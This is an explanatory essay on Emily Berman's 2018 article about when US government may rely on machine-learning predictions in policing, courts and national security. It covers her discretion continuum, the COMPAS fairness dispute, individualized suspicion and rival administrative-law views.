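# Emily Berman's "A Government of Laws and Not of Machines" (2018): when government may rely on machine learning

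## The question the article asks, and how machine learning differs from earlier government tools

Emily Berman's *A Government of Laws and Not of Machines* is a 2018 *Boston University Law Review* article about the US government's use of machine learning in policing, criminal justice and national security. Berman was then an assistant professor at the University of Houston Law Center. In machine learning, a computer builds a model from data instead of following rules that a person has written. The model is a mathematical relationship among the data that yields predictions about new cases. Police departments, courts and border agencies had begun to act on such predictions. Berman asks whether they can do so and still respect the rule of law, the principle that officials exercise power under public, stable and general rules that people can know and enforce. Her answer depends on how much discretion,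 or freedom to decide, the law leaves an official. She thinks officials should welcome the predictions when their discretion is broad, but do without them when the Constitution, a statute or a regulation closely confines the decision.

The title adapts John Adams's phrase "a government of laws, and not of men", which Chief Justice John Marshall repeated in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). For Adams, a government of men meant rule by the whim of those in power. Berman worries that a prediction nobody can explain may feel much the same to the person subject to it.

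Earlier legal writing dealt mostly with practical faults, such as racial bias, poor data and inadequate testing. Berman sets these aside by assuming that models give the right answer in 99 percent of law enforcement and national security decisions, then asks whether anything would still be wrong with relying on them. This assumption separates objections that better engineering could resolve from objections to machine learning itself, or at least to its present form, since she allows that computer scientists may one day change it.

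The 99 percent accuracy figure is an assumption, and for some uses a very generous one. A bank looking for fraud can draw on data from some nine hundred million US credit cards, about ten million of which thieves misuse each year. By contrast, terrorist attacks are so rare that many scholars doubt anyone could build a valid model from them. A high accuracy figure can also mislead. In Berman's example, a database holds one hundred people, one of them a terrorist, and a model that clears everyone is 99 percent accurate but useless. Its one mistake is a false negative, a prediction that misses a real risk. A false positive wrongly marks a person or thing as a risk. The 99 percent figure doesn't show how the errors divide between the two, so it is best read as shorthand for a tool that works.

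The article covers police patrols and investigations, the risk scores that judges consult, border screening, intelligence analysis and military targeting. Berman gives three reasons for choosing these areas. Government use of machine learning in them was already widespread and growing, much of it was secret, and a wrong prediction could deprive an innocent person of their liberty, whereas a wrong prediction from Netflix only wastes two hours on a bad film. She does not study agency decisions in general. She mentions the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs most federal agency action, only briefly, as one of several sources of limits on officials, and she does not discuss the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on handing lawmaking power to agencies or private parties. Her principle might carry over to whether an agency may use a model to award benefits or write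 regulations, but she does not analyze that question. She also does not list permitted and forbidden uses, since her stated aim is to establish the level of discretion as the variable that matters most.

### How a computer builds a model from data

Machine learning is a form of data mining, a loose term for extracting knowledge from large data sets. Berman starts by distinguishing two kinds of data mining. In the first, an analyst already has a hypothesis and writes a query to test it, such as a search for every US person in the database who has travelled to Afghanistan since 2001, or for every email to or from a certain address. In the second, which includes machine learning, the analyst has no hypothesis. The computer searches the data for patterns, and nobody can tell beforehand what it will find.

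This difference affects anyone who must later account for a decision. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study from a Washington research institution, explains that officials can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query back to its cause. But if an AI system recommends refusing someone a benefit or opening an investigation, they may be unable to explain how it reached that recommendation, or even to get the same answer twice.

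The most common way to make a predictive model is supervised learning. Berman explains it with a computer that learns to recognize pictures of cats, but a bail court is closer to her subject. Suppose a county has records on 1,000 defendants whom judges released before trial. Someone first chooses the features, which are the recorded characteristics the computer will use, such as age, number of past arrests and whether the defendant had a job. The target is the fact to predict, in this case whether the defendant came back for trial. The county knows the target for all 1,000 defendants because their cases are over. An analyst then gives the computer a training set, made up of 800 of the records with the outcomes attached. An algorithm, which is a sequence of instructions for the computer, searches the training set for a relationship between the features and the target, and that relationship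 is the model.

A model that fits all 800 cases may still be worthless. Any large body of data contains some accidental patterns, and a model that has learned them will predict poorly for new defendants. The analyst has therefore kept back the other 200 records as a test set. The computer receives their features without the outcomes, and the analyst compares its predictions with what happened. This comparison shows whether the model generalizes, meaning that it predicts well for people whose records were not used to build it.

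Often more than one model passes. Two models might each classify 196 of the 200 correctly, or 98 percent, but they may not be wrong about the same four people. Someone has to choose one, perhaps because it is simpler or needs less computing power, and that choice also unintentionally determines who will bear the mistakes. A good part of Berman's argument rests on this point.

Models also differ in how easily people can understand them. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of simple choices, which an analyst can explain in plain language. A neural network passes data through one or more hidden layers of calculation, which usually nobody can explain in plain language. More powerful methods are generally harder to understand. The result is opacity, meaning that people cannot get an understandable explanation of how a model reached its output. Trade secrecy can make opacity worse, but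 publishing the code would not eliminate it, because even experts often cannot tell from code how a program will behave. In 2018, Berman judged that research on explainable methods had not yet succeeded.

In unsupervised learning, the computer groups similar records or finds things that tend to occur together, without a target to predict. People must then decide whether the pattern means anything. Knowing which households own cats, for example, may be useful to a shop but would probably not help the police predict terrorism. Analysts can also base predictions on such patterns, but they have no test set to check them against.

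The article leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system improves through trial and reward, and generative models, which produce new text, images or code. Government use of generative models has since grown quickly, rising from 32 uses to 282 within a year at eleven agencies, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, a 2025 report from GAO, Congress's audit office. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from OMB, the White House budget office, lets agencies report AI drafting, summarizing and coding collectively because these uses are so common. Much of this falls outside Berman's question because tasks like drafting a memo don't involve making predictions about people.

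### Government uses in 2018

The practices Berman surveys range from street patrols to drone targeting. By October 2016, more than sixty local police departments were using PredPol, a commercial service that uses records of where crimes happened before to forecast where they are likely to happen next. US Customs and Border Protection's Automated Targeting System generates risk scores for cargo entering or leaving the country, and for vehicles and people crossing the land border. The FBI scored terrorism suspects from zero to one hundred using forty-eight questions, including whether the person was a religious convert, had suffered a recent loss or had immediate access to weapons. The Defense Department's Project Maven applied machine learning to aerial imagery, which was arriving in quantities too large for human analysts. Courts were consulting risk scores from tools such as COMPAS, a proprietary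 product whose racial fairness was already in dispute.

One of these examples, the FBI score, may not be machine learning as Berman defines it. It combines answers to a fixed list of questions, and the press account she relies on disclosed only that an undefined statistical method set the weights using data on past suspects. Such a scored questionnaire may or may not be opaque to the agents who fill it in. Elsewhere, Berman has to infer that machine learning is in use. She writes that the National Security Analysis Center, a Justice Department unit with access to some two billion records, is "surely employing" it, but that one can only speculate for what purpose.

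Berman acknowledges that although agencies must report their data mining to Congress every year, the details of law enforcement and security programs go into a classified annex. Later rules have made more information public, but gaps remain. Brookings counted more than 3,600 AI uses at 41 federal agencies in 2025. Law enforcement accounted for 36 percent of those at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) and 54 percent of those at the Justice Department. But the Office of Management and Budget exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and AI that forms part of a national security system from the federal AI inventory. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, also argue that DHS and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have not met even the minimal standards that do apply to them. Outsiders therefore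 still depend largely on leaks and press reports to learn about military and intelligence uses. For example, Brookings cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the Defense Department used Claude, a generative model made by Anthropic, in the operation that captured President Nicolás Maduro of Venezuela.

### DNA tests, radar guns and drug-sniffing dogs

Government used opaque tools before machine learning. Few police officers could explain how a breathalyzer measures alcohol or how a laboratory matches DNA. Berman acknowledges that DNA tests, radar guns and breathalyzers all drew complaints about opacity when they were new, and that people now generally accept them. She therefore needs to show why predictive models should not come to be accepted in the same way.

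Berman first sets aside the black boxes people use in private life. Most people don't know how their medicines or spam filters work, but they choose to use them, knowing that errors happen, and that choice gives the government no power over anyone.

Nationwide procedures, regulations and oversight govern the older official tools. For instance, a laboratory has to meet uniform quality and auditing standards before it can take part in the FBI's national DNA index. In 2018 there were no such standard requirements for predictive models. The older tools also test for one known wrong, so a driver can avoid setting off a radar gun by keeping to the speed limit. People scored by a risk model can't plan around it in this way because they don't know its features, some of which may be entirely innocent conduct.

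Berman considers the drug-sniffing dog the closest parallel to machine learning. No one can examine how the dog reaches its judgment, so the only reason to trust it is its past success, which is also the reason to trust a well-tested model. But she sees differences too. The dog must complete an accredited training program. It answers a single yes-or-no question, so everyone knows what an alert means, and a traveller can usually avoid one by not carrying drugs. Its errors also come to light quickly, because officers open the bag and find nothing. The traveller is humiliated and delayed but suffers no lasting harm. But when a judge denies bail because a model predicts flight, the defendant stays in jail and gets no chance to prove the prediction wrong. Neither does a foreign visitor whom officials turn away at the border as a threat. In such cases the false positives never show up in the data,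 so nobody can correct the model for them.

Certification is the weakest of these grounds. Berman cites doubts about the dogs, including Justice David Souter's dissent in *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), which rejected the assumption that trained dogs do not err, and an experiment in which the handlers' beliefs affected the alerts. Government could also write standards for models, and to some extent it has begun. For deployed systems that an agency classes as high-impact, OMB now asks about testing before deployment, independent review and a route of appeal for the people affected. Compliance is poor so far, which is a serious but administrative failing. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about risk.

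The point about a single known wrong is stronger, at least against models that score a whole person on many features at once. It has less force against a model that only looks for weapons in X-ray images of luggage. Whether errors soon come to light depends much more on the decision than on the tool. A model's mistakes in picking suitcases for inspection are as visible as a dog's, while a judge who denies bail on a hunch is as unlikely to be corrected as any model. The comparison therefore supports a distinction between kinds of decision better than one between machine learning and everything else, and Berman goes on to distinguish between decisions.

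A remaining objection is that people are opaque too. Police officers sometimes give false or pretextual explanations for what they do, and juries give none at all. Berman answers that the legal system was built for human decision-makers and constrains them in ways that it does not constrain predictive models. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer must have an objectively valid justification for a stop, whatever her real motive. Detailed rules govern what evidence jurors may see and which factors they may consider. Jurors must agree unanimously or by a majority, and their verdict may be overturned if one of them voices racial prejudice. A case reaches a jury only after a finding of probable cause, a decision to prosecute and, in the federal system, a grand jury indictment.

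This answer concedes that some decisions can be acceptable even when the reasons behind them stay hidden. Under *Whren*, a court decides whether lawful grounds for a stop existed, not why the officer made it, and jury deliberations are secret. Berman finds both acceptable because of the rules around them. A legislature could put some comparable rules around a model by restricting the data that go into it or the decisions that officials may base on it. It would have more trouble replacing the opportunity to ask questions, because a court can have an officer explain what she saw and why it made her suspicious, but has no equivalent way to examine an opaque model.

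## Berman's argument: use predictions where the law leaves discretion, avoid them where it does not

Whether it matters that a court cannot question a model depends on what the rule of law is supposed to protect. Berman adopts five elements that most modern accounts share, rather than offering her own theory. People must be able to understand the law and comply with it. The law must actually guide their conduct, stay stable, and bind officials as well as private citizens. People also need procedures for challenging government decisions and demanding reasons for them. Real legal systems partly fall short of this. For example, some regulations confuse lay readers, and some opinions of the court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance remain secret. Berman therefore treats the rule of law as a matter of degree, so she can later insist on it more strictly for some decisions than for others.

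Berman argues that these elements serve three values. People who know the rules in advance can plan their lives and largely decide for themselves whether to risk attracting the state's attention. Officials who must follow known rules and answer for their decisions cannot use power arbitrarily, for instance against someone who has offended them. And a government that works this way has a claim to legitimacy, meaning it deserves respect and public acceptance. Berman is more cautious about legitimacy than about the other two values, since a government can follow the rule of law and still lack it.

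### How machine learning strains these values

Opacity strains all three values. Berman concedes that the law stays public and only the method of administering it is secret, but a hidden feature that raises someone's risk score works much like a secret rule, and people cannot plan around it. Opacity also weakens the check on arbitrary power. If an official's only ground for acting is that the algorithm picked you out, you have nothing to argue against, and the official cannot give you a better reason even if willing. Legitimacy suffers because nobody can confirm that officials are following the rules. If the most powerful methods are also the hardest to understand, as she believes, then more accurate models will tend to do worse by the standards of the rule of law.

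Berman next objects that a model's errors fall on people arbitrarily, since equally accurate models can be wrong about different people. If a county tries two models on 1,000 defendants and each is 98 percent accurate, each makes 20 errors. The choice of model then decides the outcome for anywhere from 0 to 40 people, depending on how much the errors overlap. A defendant jailed because the county bought one model instead of the other cannot trace that result to anything they did.

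A model also makes errors because it can use only the facts that someone has supplied. Psychologists call this the broken leg problem. A man who has gone to the movies every Friday for a year will probably go this Friday too, unless he has just broken his leg. Likewise, a defendant may look like a flight risk in every recorded respect but have decided, after the shock of her arrest, to turn her life around. Unlike the model, a judge can take account of a surprising fact like this.

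Berman acknowledges that human decisions produce false positives too, but replies that these at least rest on a person's reasoning. This reply is incomplete, because a defendant might also lose her liberty by coming before a strict judge instead of a lenient one, which has no more to do with her conduct than the county's choice of software does. The difference is that the strict judge can give reasons and another court can review them. The objection to arbitrary errors therefore depends heavily on the objection to opacity.

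Screening more people produces more errors, and the rarer the threat, the larger the share of flagged people who are innocent. Berman calculates that a model with 99 percent accuracy would identify three million suspected terrorists in a population of 300 million. How many of those suspicions would be correct depends on the number of real terrorists. Suppose there are 3,000, and the model flags 99 percent of them (its sensitivity) and clears 99 percent of everyone else (its specificity). It then flags 2,970 terrorists and misses 30, but it also flags 1 percent of the other 299,997,000 people, which is 2,999,970. Only about one in 1,000 of the people it flags is a terrorist.

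Nobody could justify an arrest on those odds. But picking people at random would find one terrorist in every 100,000, and the test improves on that about a hundredfold, so investigators might sensibly use the flag to decide where to look first. How good a prediction has to be therefore depends on what the government plans to do with it.

The third trait is that people building a model make choices that nobody can see in the result. Even a simple feature such as income requires a decision, since a programmer can record it as an exact figure, as above or below some line, or in bands of $10,000 or $50,000. Someone must also decide which errors to tolerate. False positives tend to burden individuals and false negatives to burden society, so one designer might give priority to sparing innocent travelers, while another would rather inconvenience ten travelers than let one terrorist board a plane.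 Berman regards these as policy decisions that deserve public debate, but security officials or their software suppliers make them, and the public sees only what looks like a mathematical calculation.

### Which kind of equality? The COMPAS dispute

The best-known example of such a choice concerns COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool that courts consult. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined the scores of about 10,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk label that proved wrong, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Bias in criminal risk scores is mathematically inevitable, researchers say* (2017). Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that its scores were about 60 percent accurate for both races. The tool also does not use a defendant's race as an input, according to *Fairness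 in machine learning* (2020).

Both sides could be right because they measured different things. Northpointe measured how well a score predicted new offenses in each group. ProPublica measured the false-positive rate, which is the share of people labeled high risk among those whom police did not arrest again. The invented figures below show how the two measures can give conflicting results.

| | Group A | Group B |
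|---|---|---|
| People with a score | 100 | 100 |
| Later rearrests | 50 | 40 |
| High-risk labels | 75 | 50 |
| Rearrests among people labeled high risk | 45 of 75 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Rearrests among people labeled low risk | 5 of 25 (20%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| False-positive rate | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

Each label means the same thing in both groups, which is roughly what researchers mean by a calibrated score. Yet an innocent member of Group A is almost twice as likely to get the high-risk label, because rearrest is more common in that group. The conflict disappears in special cases. One, according to *Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (2021), is when the groups have the same base rate, which here is the rate of rearrest.

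Berman reports that four teams of researchers independently concluded that equal accuracy makes unequal false-positive rates unavoidable. She takes this to show that the disparity in COMPAS was a design choice, and that programmers at a for-profit company had decided what racial equality would mean in court. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016), which uses the same Broward County data, likewise describes fairness as "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one".

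Later work has weakened the mathematical claim but not this point. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) proves that a tool can sometimes issue calibrated scores and also sort people into high and low risk with equal error rates, and demonstrates this on COMPAS. Equal accuracy and equal false-positive rates are therefore sometimes compatible, as long as the tool treats its scores and its recommendations separately. But a designer still has to decide whether to aim for both, and there is no agreement that this is the right aim. *Fairness in machine learning*, for instance, argues against using equal false-positive rates to measure fairness.

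### The discretion continuum

Berman objects most strongly to machine learning where officials have the least discretion. She admits that this may seem counterintuitive, since the rule of law exists to restrain officials. Her reason is that an arbitrary decision does more harm when the consequences of a government action are worse, so the rule of law matters more there. Existing law generally reflects this by giving officials less discretion as the potential harm to innocent people rises. The amount of discretion in a decision is therefore a guide to how strictly the rule of law should apply to it.

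Berman arranges decisions along what she calls the discretion continuum. Officials have the most discretion over choices such as where to send police patrols, whom to watch in a public place and which suitcase to open at the border. Bag searches at a subway checkpoint also belong here because police need no suspicion of any particular passenger. Further along the continuum, an officer needs reasonable suspicion of a crime to stop and frisk someone, and probable cause to make an arrest or search a home. To detain someone before trial as dangerous, the government must show by clear and convincing evidence that the person poses an identified threat. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

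Where a decision falls between discretion and constraint depends on all the legal limits around it, including those that apply at a later stage. Prosecutors and military commanders make many choices freely, but Berman puts charging and targeting at the constrained end because criminal procedure and the laws of war surround them. This approach makes some decisions hard to place. She lists nominations to the No-Fly List as high-discretion decisions, but elsewhere she uses putting someone on that list as an example of a decision for which a model cannot supply the necessary reasons. The nomination and the ban are different steps, but a prediction that officials make freely at the first step can determine what happens to the traveler at the second.

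Where officials have the most discretion, a model mostly replaces hunches, and sometimes prejudice. Courts already prefer fixed rules in these cases. Police at a drunk-driving checkpoint may have to stop every tenth car, and a federal appeals court upheld New York's subway searches partly because officers followed a formula in choosing whom to search. A model could restrain officers in the same way and also direct them to better targets. Berman imagines one that recommends a checkpoint at the West 4th Street station on the second Friday of every month from March to October. The model would save effort if it were more accurate than the officers, even if it were less than 99 percent accurate. Berman also considers whether political pressure might already restrain such visible programs, but replies that the same biases can affect politics.

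The drawbacks of machine learning are minor where the law leaves officials broad discretion. Nobody has a right to know where the next patrol will go, and a mistake usually means a bag search or more police on the street. This assumes that designers keep improper bias out of the model and do not let false positives fall mainly on particular groups. Berman acknowledges that COMPAS shows how difficult this can be, but thinks a model is still an improvement if it is more objective than the people it replaces.

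Where the law leaves officials little discretion, it already does much of what a model might do. An officer who needs probable cause cannot act on a mere hunch, which also saves police the effort of pursuing people without evidence. Outside criminal investigations, due process gives people notice of a decision that affects their liberty or property and a chance to contest it, and the Administrative Procedure Act forbids arbitrary decisions by agencies. All these rules are based on reason-giving, the duty to state grounds that the affected person can understand and dispute. Predictions therefore add less here, and they interfere with the protections that people most need.

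Berman uses astrology to illustrate the problem. If a judge announced that Capricorns aged 18 to 25 without stable family ties were likely to jump bail, everyone would see that the star sign was irrelevant. A model might have found the same pattern in its data without the defendant or the judge ever knowing. A defendant can ordinarily argue that the police had a fact wrong or that the facts did not amount to probable cause, but she cannot challenge a model's output this way when nobody can explain the model's features and weights. A judge asked to approve a search based on that output likewise has no basis for approving it.

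Existing safeguards often fail. Officers invent reasons for stops, and people under secret surveillance seldom get to challenge it. Berman nevertheless holds that even flawed human reasons do less harm to the rule of law than much more accurate predictions would. This is the most demanding part of her argument because, if models are more accurate, refusing to use them where the law leaves little discretion means accepting more mistaken searches and detentions in return for decisions that people can question.

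Some scholars propose a compromise in which the prediction is only one factor and a human makes the final decision. Berman replies in a footnote that a judge or police officer would not know how much weight to give the prediction or how much other evidence to require. She adds that people tend to rely too heavily on computers, so the prediction might determine the outcome in practice. Elsewhere she cites research in which people trusted an algorithm less after seeing it make a mistake. Together, the two findings suggest that officials may sometimes give a prediction too much weight and sometimes too little.

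Berman does not say exactly where along the continuum the drawbacks begin to outweigh the benefits. She gives the stop and frisk as an example where reasonable people can differ. Some would treat a stop like a patrol because reasonable suspicion is easy to establish, while others would treat it like an arrest.

### Why probability is not individualized suspicion

The Fourth Amendment requires individualized suspicion for most searches and arrests, meaning facts about the particular person and not only a statistical likelihood. Berman argues from two Supreme Court cases that even a likelihood above 50 percent does not meet this requirement by itself.

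*Wong Sun v. United States* (1963) arose from a tip. Federal agents in San Francisco arrested Hom Way in June 1959, and he told them he had bought heroin from "Blackie Toy", who owned a laundry on Leavenworth Street. The agents went to Oye's Laundry on that street and arrested its operator, James Wah Toy. The U.S. Supreme Court found nothing in the record to show that he was Blackie Toy, and held that the agents lacked probable cause. The dissenters thought the tip was specific enough, since the officers had found their man within an hour.

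In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police had a valid warrant to search a tavern for drugs and frisked every customer inside. The Court held that officers needed a reasonable suspicion "directed at the person to be frisked", and that a person's presence in a suspicious place was not enough to meet that standard.

These cases firmly establish that suspicion must attach to a particular person. They give weaker support to the claim that probability alone can never be enough, however high, because neither case involved a high probability. Nobody knew how likely it was that James Wah Toy was the dealer, or what share of the tavern's customers were armed or carrying drugs. Berman quotes another scholar, who observes that the Supreme Court had never considered a stop justified solely by an explicit probability of crime. The same scholar notes that lower courts had upheld arrest warrants based on DNA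 matches, which are statements of probability.

### An 80 percent chance of drugs in the car

Two years later, Berman addressed this gap in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data* (2020), an *Iowa Law Review* article. She imagines an officer who stops a car for rolling through a stoplight. When the officer enters the license plate, her computer reports that a model with 80 percent accuracy predicts the car is carrying drugs. The officer searches the trunk and finds them. Berman argues that the prediction did not give the officer probable cause, and that no higher percentage would have. In her view, accuracy is necessary, since a standard that seldom led police to criminals would be useless, but it is never sufficient.

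Her reason is that evidence should explain why police chose this person over anyone else. She borrows an example in which a reliable study finds drugs in 60 percent of Harvard dorm rooms. That figure applies equally to every room, whereas marijuana smoke coming from under one door points to that room. If police find no marijuana in the room with the smoke, something unusual must explain the smoke, but if they find no drugs in a room they picked because of the study, no explanation is needed, because the room was one of the other 40 percent.

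The same difference appears when two kinds of evidence are equally likely to be wrong. Suppose a blue bus causes an accident, and the evidence against a company is either that it owns 80 percent of the city's blue buses or that an eyewitness who is right 80 percent of the time identified it. A court can ask whether it was dark or the witness had forgotten her glasses, but it can't test a market share that way. Berman connects this chance to question the evidence with dignity, autonomy and procedural justice, which she thinks individualized suspicion protects along with privacy. It is not enough to tell an innocent person that the model must have gotten her case wrong.

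The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued that all evidence is generalization. A ban on pit bulls generalizes about a breed, but a ban on dogs that have bitten someone also generalizes, because some of those dogs will never bite again. Berman answers that judging a dog by its past conduct is different from judging it by its breed. She concedes, though, that calling evidence "individualized" is more a legal conclusion than a description of fact. Her distinction also gives little reason to reject a model that uses only the driver's own conduct, such as routes and purchases. Against such a model, Berman has to rely on other objections, chiefly that the driver cannot contest an opaque model and that no model considers every relevant circumstance.

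One of Berman's examples also shows the danger of trusting human judgment. In an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, participants were told that 85 percent of a city's cabs were green and 15 percent were blue, and that a witness who could tell the colors apart 80 percent of the time said a blue cab had caused an accident. The probability that the cab was blue is 41 percent, but participants put it at 80 percent. Berman uses the experiment to show that people reason through stories instead of statistics, but an error this large is also a good argument for giving statistics some role.

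In a footnote, Berman qualifies her claim that no percentage is enough. She allows that some DNA evidence may be so reliable that it counts as a justification, and that computer models might one day be as reliable. But on her own theory, greater accuracy alone should not be enough to make something a justification. She also gives a reason for treating DNA evidence differently that fits her theory better. The normal explanation for finding a person's DNA somewhere is that the person was there, and a model that only reports correlations provides no such explanation.

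The 2020 article goes further than the 2018 one. Berman now objects to any purely statistical evidence, whether a person or a machine produces it, and regards opaque algorithms as an especially bad form of it, so even a model that everyone could understand would not be enough. She also applies the rule to brief investigative stops, which she had earlier left open. And she doubts that a numerical threshold would restrain the police, because the government can collect enough data to find grounds to suspect almost anyone, and officers would still choose whom to pursue.

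Her view of predictive policing has also become less favorable. In 2018 she wrote that police could check whether a forecast of crime in a neighborhood was accurate. In 2020 she pointed out that officers who follow such a forecast will find crime where they look for it, and their arrests will seem to confirm the model. They might have found just as many drugs on the local college campus if they had searched there. She does not withdraw her advice that police may use predictions to plan patrols. But if arrests cannot show whether a forecast was right, it is harder to know whether the model directs officers better than their own hunches would.

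## Administrative law: rival views, and how later work has used the article

Berman mentions the Administrative Procedure Act only a few times, and she treats its bar on "arbitrary and capricious" decisions as one more limit on officials, which applies even where no constitutional right is at stake. She does not ask what explanation a court would accept from an agency that relied on a model, although the reach of her rule depends on the answer. If the Act seriously constrains agencies, most decisions that courts can review fall at the constrained end of her discretion continuum, where agencies should not use predictions. Many of those decisions would fall closer to the discretionary end if the Act is only a weak constraint, because Berman thinks forgiving standards reduce discretion very little.

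Berman's concern about delegation is that suppliers and programmers make policy out of public view. One federal proposal, the Extreme Vetting Initiative, called for estimating how likely an applicant was to become a positively contributing member of society. Someone has to define that phrase before a computer can score anyone on it. Berman quotes a programmer who thought that working out whether a system was right or wrong was "not our job". She also draws on the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who sees argument over what a legal standard means as part of law itself. When government relies on a model, that argument moves into the design of the software, where the public cannot take part. She presents this as a failure of democracy and does not claim that it breaches the Constitution.

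### Reasons about a model and reasons about a person

In *Regulating by Robot*, published a year before Berman's article, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) argued that existing administrative law could accommodate machine learning. They wrote about agencies that regulate food, pipelines and financial markets or decide claims for benefits. They left out policing and national security because other scholars were already studying them, so their subject mostly falls outside Berman's.

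Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court sets aside agency action that lacks a reasoned basis. Under the leading case, *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), there must be a rational connection between the facts an agency found and the choice it made. An agency fails the test if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider, ignores an important aspect of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or reaches an implausible result. Coglianese and Lehr think an agency can explain a model well enough to pass by disclosing its inputs, method and objective function, which is the quantity the algorithm maximizes or minimizes, such as the number of wrong predictions. They accept that analysts usually cannot use such a model to show that one thing caused another.

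Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, adds testing to the list. An agency could show that its model meets the stated objective at least as well as the process it replaces. Coglianese compares this to relying on a thermometer. An official who fines a food processor for storing food too warm must show that the thermometer reports temperatures accurately, but need not explain how it works.

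The comparison holds when the instrument measures the legally relevant fact. The processor has to keep the food cool, and if it doubts the reading it can offer one from another thermometer. A prediction of risk is harder to check. In a footnote, Coglianese and Lehr describe a regulator that orders a pipeline shut down because a model predicts it will fail. Physical evidence may not be able to show that the pipeline is safe, so the operator has to look for mistakes in the algorithm instead. This is close to Berman's complaint that a person facing an opaque prediction has nothing to argue against.

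Coglianese and Lehr also rely on the deference that courts show to technical judgments. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a nuclear regulator's assumption that long-term storage of radioactive waste would have no environmental impact. The Court said judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", as opposed to "simple findings of fact". A decision that a claimant is too ill to work looks more like a finding of fact, even if a sophisticated model produces it. The case therefore gives more support to using a model in writing a general rule than to using one to make decisions about individuals.

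Averill (2024), in *Algorithmic Reason-Giving, Arbitrary and Capricious Review*, defends general reasons differently, by likening algorithms to agency policies. Any large agency has to trade individual consideration against central management, a tension Averill thinks it can manage but never eliminate. On this view, a model only gives an old problem "a new flavor". The comparison is fair to agencies, which could not decide millions of cases without general policies. But a person can read a written policy and argue that it does not cover her, which she cannot do with an opaque model.

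The reasons an agency must give depend on the kind of decision it is making. Coglianese and Lehr's next article, *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2018), maintains that an agency does enough by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. The published version (2019) sets out the legal requirements. When a statute calls for a formal hearing, the Administrative Procedure Act requires findings and reasons on every material issue of fact, law or discretion. An agency that makes a rule through public comment must give only a concise statement of the rule's basis and purpose. Under *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), an agency need not explain why it investigates one company and not another.

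That last category matches Berman's high-discretion decisions almost exactly, and the two sides agree that agencies may use a model to choose targets in such cases. They disagree over formal decisions about individuals. An agency can justify adopting a model for these decisions by explaining the model's purpose, design and testing, but that explanation is the same for everyone the model scores, including those it scores wrongly.

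### Due process and the acceptable rate of error

Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a disability benefits case, courts decide how much notice and hearing due process requires by weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistaken decision together with the value of further safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Coglianese and Lehr expect models to do well on this test because models can reduce both errors and costs. They make an exception for state welfare benefits, where *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) may still entitle recipients to appear in person before the official who decides.

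Coglianese and Lehr then look for the error rate that courts will tolerate. In *Mathews*, the Court found a 3.3 percent reversal rate on appeal low enough to allow benefits to be stopped without a prior hearing. A later court accepted 4.4 percent, and others rejected rates of 50 percent and above. Between these rates the cases follow no pattern. One court called an error rate of about 19 percent "slight", while a rate of about 12 percent was treated as "high" in another case. Coglianese and Lehr conclude that a model with an error rate below 5 percent would probably be acceptable.

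They point out that a reversal rate includes only mistakes that somebody appealed, so it understates the true number, whereas a model's error rate on test data includes every mistake in the test. An agency could get a comparable reversal rate for the model by delaying the effect of each automated decision and letting people ask for a hearing.

Berman objects even to a hypothetical model that is wrong only 1 percent of the time, well within the 5 percent limit. She cites *Mathews* too, but reads its concern with accuracy as a demand for individualized decisions that are not arbitrary. The opinion gives her some support, since the Court warned that "bare statistics" rarely measure the fairness of a procedure. Even a 1 percent error rate can also affect many people. According to Coglianese, the Social Security Administration handles as many as 2.5 million disability claims a year. If a model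 decided all of them with 99 percent accuracy, 25,000 people would get the wrong answer each year, and each would need some way to show it.

Coglianese and Lehr concede that it will "seldom if ever" be easy to tell why a model made a particular prediction, so it will be hard to know what evidence would correct it. Few claimants could examine an algorithm themselves, and most lawyers and hearing officers lack the skill. They propose examining the model in advance. The agency would put it through a public rulemaking, with an expert committee or peer review, or appoint independent statisticians to oversee it. This would expose a badly built model and also reveal its hidden policy choices, which Berman wants. It would not help someone whose case is an exception that a well-built model misses.

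Coglianese later argued that an automated agency might lack empathy even if it were accurate and lawful, so administrative law should make sure that people can still speak to a human being who acknowledges their predicament. This brings him somewhat closer to Berman, who thinks that people accept a burden more readily when someone can explain what prompted it.

### Delegation to a machine

Under the nondelegation doctrine, when Congress hands lawmaking power to an agency, it must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but courts have accepted principles as vague as acting in the public interest. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a model easily satisfies this requirement because it cannot run without an objective stated in mathematical terms. Coglianese has since suggested that automation might lead Congress to write clearer statutes.

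Courts are more suspicious when Congress gives power to private parties. Coglianese and Lehr argue that a machine is different because it has no self-interest, officials can reject its output or switch it off, and it works like a measuring instrument. To support the comparison with a measuring instrument, they cite *Prometheus Radio Project v. FCC* (2004), in which the Federal Communications Commission relied on a private company, Arbitron, to measure local radio markets. An appeals court found no improper delegation because the Commission still decided which station owners could combine. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private company calculated the figures behind a charge on telephone carriers, and the Court upheld the arrangement because the company remained subordinate to the Commission.

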